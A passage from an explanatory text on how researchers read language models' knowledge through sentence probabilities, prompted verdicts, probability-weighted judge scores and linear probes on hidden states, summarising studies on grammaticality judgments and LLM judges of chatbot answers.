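The probes also had to transfer from the original model to the retrained one, and none of them had been trained on the sign itself. Training a probe directly on the sign might give a higher AUC, but developers couldn't do this for ordinary models, which don't add such a sign.

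## Choosing the better of two texts

As the Volvo example showed, scores can rank answers correctly even when every score is too low. For the same reason, comparing two texts is often easier than judging one. Linguists use such comparisons to test what a model has learned about grammar, and developers use them to grade chatbots' answers.

Smaller models identified the grammatical sentence more accurately when researchers compared the probabilities of the two sentences, while the largest models did better when asked. Linear probes were more accurate than the models' stated verdicts in nearly every test of answer quality.

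### The probability of a sentence

As with a short answer, multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence, or in logarithms:

log P(sentence) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + …

A researcher can test a model's grammar without asking it a question. A model that has learned that "every child" takes a singular verb should give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied".

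Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this method with asking. They tested three Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on 735 pairs of English sentences. Some prompts asked whether a single sentence was good English, and others showed both sentences and asked which was better. Comparing the sentences' probabilities was generally at least as accurate as asking. Models that did better than chance were more accurate when the prompt showed both sentences than when it showed one.

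The questions themselves led to worse predictions. Hu and Levy also read the answers from token probabilities ("Yes" against "No", or "1" against "2"), so the gap between the methods didn't come from turning logits into text. For single sentences, a bias towards one label could explain part of the gap.

In a small test in Mandarin, asking GPT-3.5 to compare two sentences was about 80% accurate, while comparing the probabilities it assigned to them was 60% accurate. Hu and Levy suggest that the model needed some Chinese text before a sentence to estimate its probability well, and the prompts provided that text.

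Comparing sentences also requires more access than logit probing. The researcher needs the probability of every token in a chosen text, and many of those tokens won't be among the 20 most likely. OpenAI removed this kind of access for one of its last suitable models two days before the paper was accepted.

### How meaning affects the comparison

A sentence can be improbable because it breaks a rule or because people rarely have reason to say it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, separate the two with a simple model. A speaker chooses a message m with probability P(m) and makes a grammatical error with a small probability ε. If there are K possible errors, the probabilities of the correct sentence and of a version with one particular error are roughly:

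P(correct) = P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(error) = P(m) × ε × (1 − ε) / K

Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε. The probability of the message cancels, so the comparison depends only on grammar. With ε = 1% and K = 10, the correct sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the incorrect one.

This works only if both sentences express nearly the same message. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". If people talk about an unnamed man going to the store 5,000 times as often as they talk about someone called Cordelia doing so, and make this error once in 1,000 times, the ungrammatical sentence is five times as probable. A model that assigns it the higher probability may still have learned the rule. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one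 moon.

The same reasoning implies that no single probability cut-off can reliably separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Hu and colleagues confirmed this on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair tended to be high or low together, as expected if the message largely determines both.

### Do models have access to their own sentence probabilities?

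*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) reports the same comparison on 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. The researchers used 1,048 pairs of sentences and eight prompts, and again read the answers from token probabilities. Models below 70 billion parameters were more accurate when the researchers compared sentence probabilities, consistent with Hu and Levy's result, but models with 70 billion or more were more accurate when asked.

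Both methods were accurate, but they often disagreed about which pairs a model got wrong. Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as Fleiss's kappa, was only about 0.25.

Song and colleagues then tested whether a model has privileged access to its own sentence probabilities. If it does, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. The OLMo family allows a strict test because some of its models differ only in the random seed used in training. On the pairs where models disagreed, a model's answers correlated at 0.134 with its own sentence probabilities and at 0.145 with those of other OLMo models. The difference wasn't significant, and the other models also showed no sign of privileged access.

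The researchers treat sentence probabilities as the direct measure of a model's knowledge of grammar. This is debatable because even sentences that differ by one word can mean different things. The largest models' answers were also more accurate than their sentence probabilities, which would be surprising if asking gave only a distorted version of the same knowledge. A model may learn about grammar both by predicting sentences and by reading discussions of what is correct, and asking it may draw on these two sources differently than comparing probabilities does.

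### A linear probe trained on damaged sentences

A linear probe could separate grammar from meaning if its training labels depended only on grammar. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made such labels automatically in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged each one by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. One damaged sentence was "It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come". Claude Opus 4.6 checked a sample and judged about 94% of the damaged sentences in it ungrammatical.

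They trained linear probes on the hidden state of each sentence's last token in six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They then tested the probes on three existing collections of English sentences, whose errors are much subtler than shuffled words. The table gives the range of results across the six models.

| | Sentence probability | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, pairs in the right order | 75–80% | 80–88% |
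| BLiMP, AUC over all sentences | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.64–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.52–0.54 | 0.58–0.69 |

The two BLiMP rows use the same sentences and scores. Sentence probability does fairly well within pairs, where the messages are similar, but it is not much better than guessing when any two sentences can be compared. The probe's lead is larger in the second test.

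The probe's lead also depends on the type of error. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe raised accuracy on quantifiers such as "every" from 62% to 84%, but lowered it from 82% to 74% on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words the reader can fill in.

To check whether the probe was detecting unlikely messages, Wang, Qiu and colleagues tested it on pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe was worse than sentence probability at picking the more plausible sentence, as expected if it detects grammar. Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with sentence probability (0.09 to 0.47).

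The English-trained probe transferred to six other languages, where its AUC matched or exceeded sentence probability's in every comparison. But for matched pairs in Dutch, sentence probability was more accurate in all four models tested. The sentences in a good pair already convey the same message, so a probe has less advantage over sentence probability.

The probes also beat asking the models about grammar in a prompt with worked examples. But these were base models, some too small to make much use of examples, so the result doesn't show that a probe would beat asking a large instruction-tuned model. The probes had also learned from up to 80,000 labelled sentences, while comparing sentence probabilities requires no labels.

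In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) used a simpler probe with only 1,600 labelled sentences. They subtracted the average hidden state of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones and used the difference as the probe's direction. Across 25 models, the probe's accuracy on pairs ranged from 13.4 percentage points below sentence probability's to 6.9 points above. The probe was less accurate than sentence probability in small models and tended to be more accurate only in larger ones.

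Their best control reversed the usual link between grammar and probability. They trained the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so a probe relying on probability would learn the wrong rule. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model, which is strong evidence that the probe detects something other than sentence probability.

### Averaging a judge's scores

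Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when a language model judges chatbots' answers, the average of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, usually works better than the score it writes. The example below uses invented probabilities for two answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0% | 5% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 4 | 4.05 |
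| Answer B | 5% | 10% | 30% | 45% | 10% | 4 | 3.45 |

The mean for A is 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.05. The written scores would tie, although the judge's probability of a 5 is three times as high for A as for B.

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested four judges on a scale from 1 to 9, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows how often each judge preferred the better answer in RewardBench's 2,985 pairs when it scored each answer separately and without written reasoning.

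| | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Most of the gain comes from breaking ties. Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of the pairs, and the mean chose the better answer in 69% of those. A tie earns half a point, so breaking ties this well adds 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or about 6.7 percentage points, out of a total gain of 7.1. Even on a scale from 1 to 99, the written scores still tied on 24% of the pairs.

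Asking the judge for a brief explanation before the score often made the mean less useful. It lowered the accuracy of Llama's mean scores from 79.3% to 72.7%. The explanation commits the judge to one line of reasoning, which narrows the distribution of scores. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one explanation prompt for each way of judging, so a better one might do less harm.

When GPT-4o was given both answers and asked which was better, its written verdicts were nearly as accurate as its averaged probabilities (89.7% compared with 90.5%). The written verdicts were also more accurate than the mean of its separate scores. This approach didn't work for Llama, whose written verdicts were only 58.9% accurate without an explanation.

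### Linear probes on a judge's hidden states

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge's hidden states contain more information than its logits. They used 15 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. Three datasets concerned the quality of summaries and stories, three tested common sense, and another contained people's preferences between chatbots' answers.

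For each pair of texts, the researchers wrote two prompts that differed only in the last token. One ended by saying the better text was "Choice 1", the other "Choice 2". They took the hidden state of the last token in each prompt, subtracted the average hidden state for all prompts with the same ending, and subtracted one result from the other.

Suppose the average hidden state is (3, 0) after "1" and (1, 0) after "2". For one pair of summaries, the hidden states are (4, 2) and (2, −1). Subtracting the averages removes the effect of the digit itself and leaves (1, 2) and (1, −1). Subtracting the second of these from the first removes what the two prompts share, such as the topic of the summaries. The result, (0, 3), should mostly reflect which verdict fits the texts better.

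The supervised probe learns from human preferences which direction in these differences predicts the better text. The unsupervised probe uses the direction along which the differences vary most, which it can find without labels, but someone still has to determine which end of that direction means "Choice 1".

The researchers tested the probes against separate scores, probability-weighted scores and direct comparisons. For the direct comparisons, they read the probabilities of "1" and "2" and averaged over both orders of the texts, so a consistent preference for one position can't explain the probes' advantage.

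On the six datasets about text quality and common sense, the unsupervised probe beat these methods for every model except the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Within a model family, a small model's probe almost always beat the answers of much larger models. On the chatbot preferences, both kinds of probe reached F1 scores of about 0.8. A probe takes two passes through the model per comparison, the same as asking in both orders.

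Supervised probes trained on 5,000 examples did better still, especially on text quality. Some of that gain probably comes from the probes learning the raters' standards, which the judge's prompt described only briefly. Maiya and colleagues didn't report a text-only baseline, such as always choosing the longer answer.

Gemma judges fine-tuned on the same number of examples didn't beat the supervised probes. They came much closer on common sense than on text quality, where they did worse than even the unsupervised probe. The researchers expect fine-tuning to beat the probes with enough labelled data, but they trained for only one pass through 5,000 examples.

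The unsupervised probes usually transferred to new tasks better than the supervised ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, a supervised probe trained on ratings of news summaries had an F1 score of 0.67 on questions about the timing of events, compared with 0.95 for an unsupervised one. On any test set, the unsupervised probes scored almost the same whichever dataset they were trained on, and most of their directions were similar, so they seem to detect a signal common to many kinds of comparison.

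But the judges don't appear to need that signal to reach a verdict. When Maiya and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the last token's hidden state at every layer, the judges' F1 scores changed by at most 0.03. The probes read hidden states from prompts that already contained a verdict, so they may detect whether the model agrees with a stated verdict. The model could use different features to choose one.
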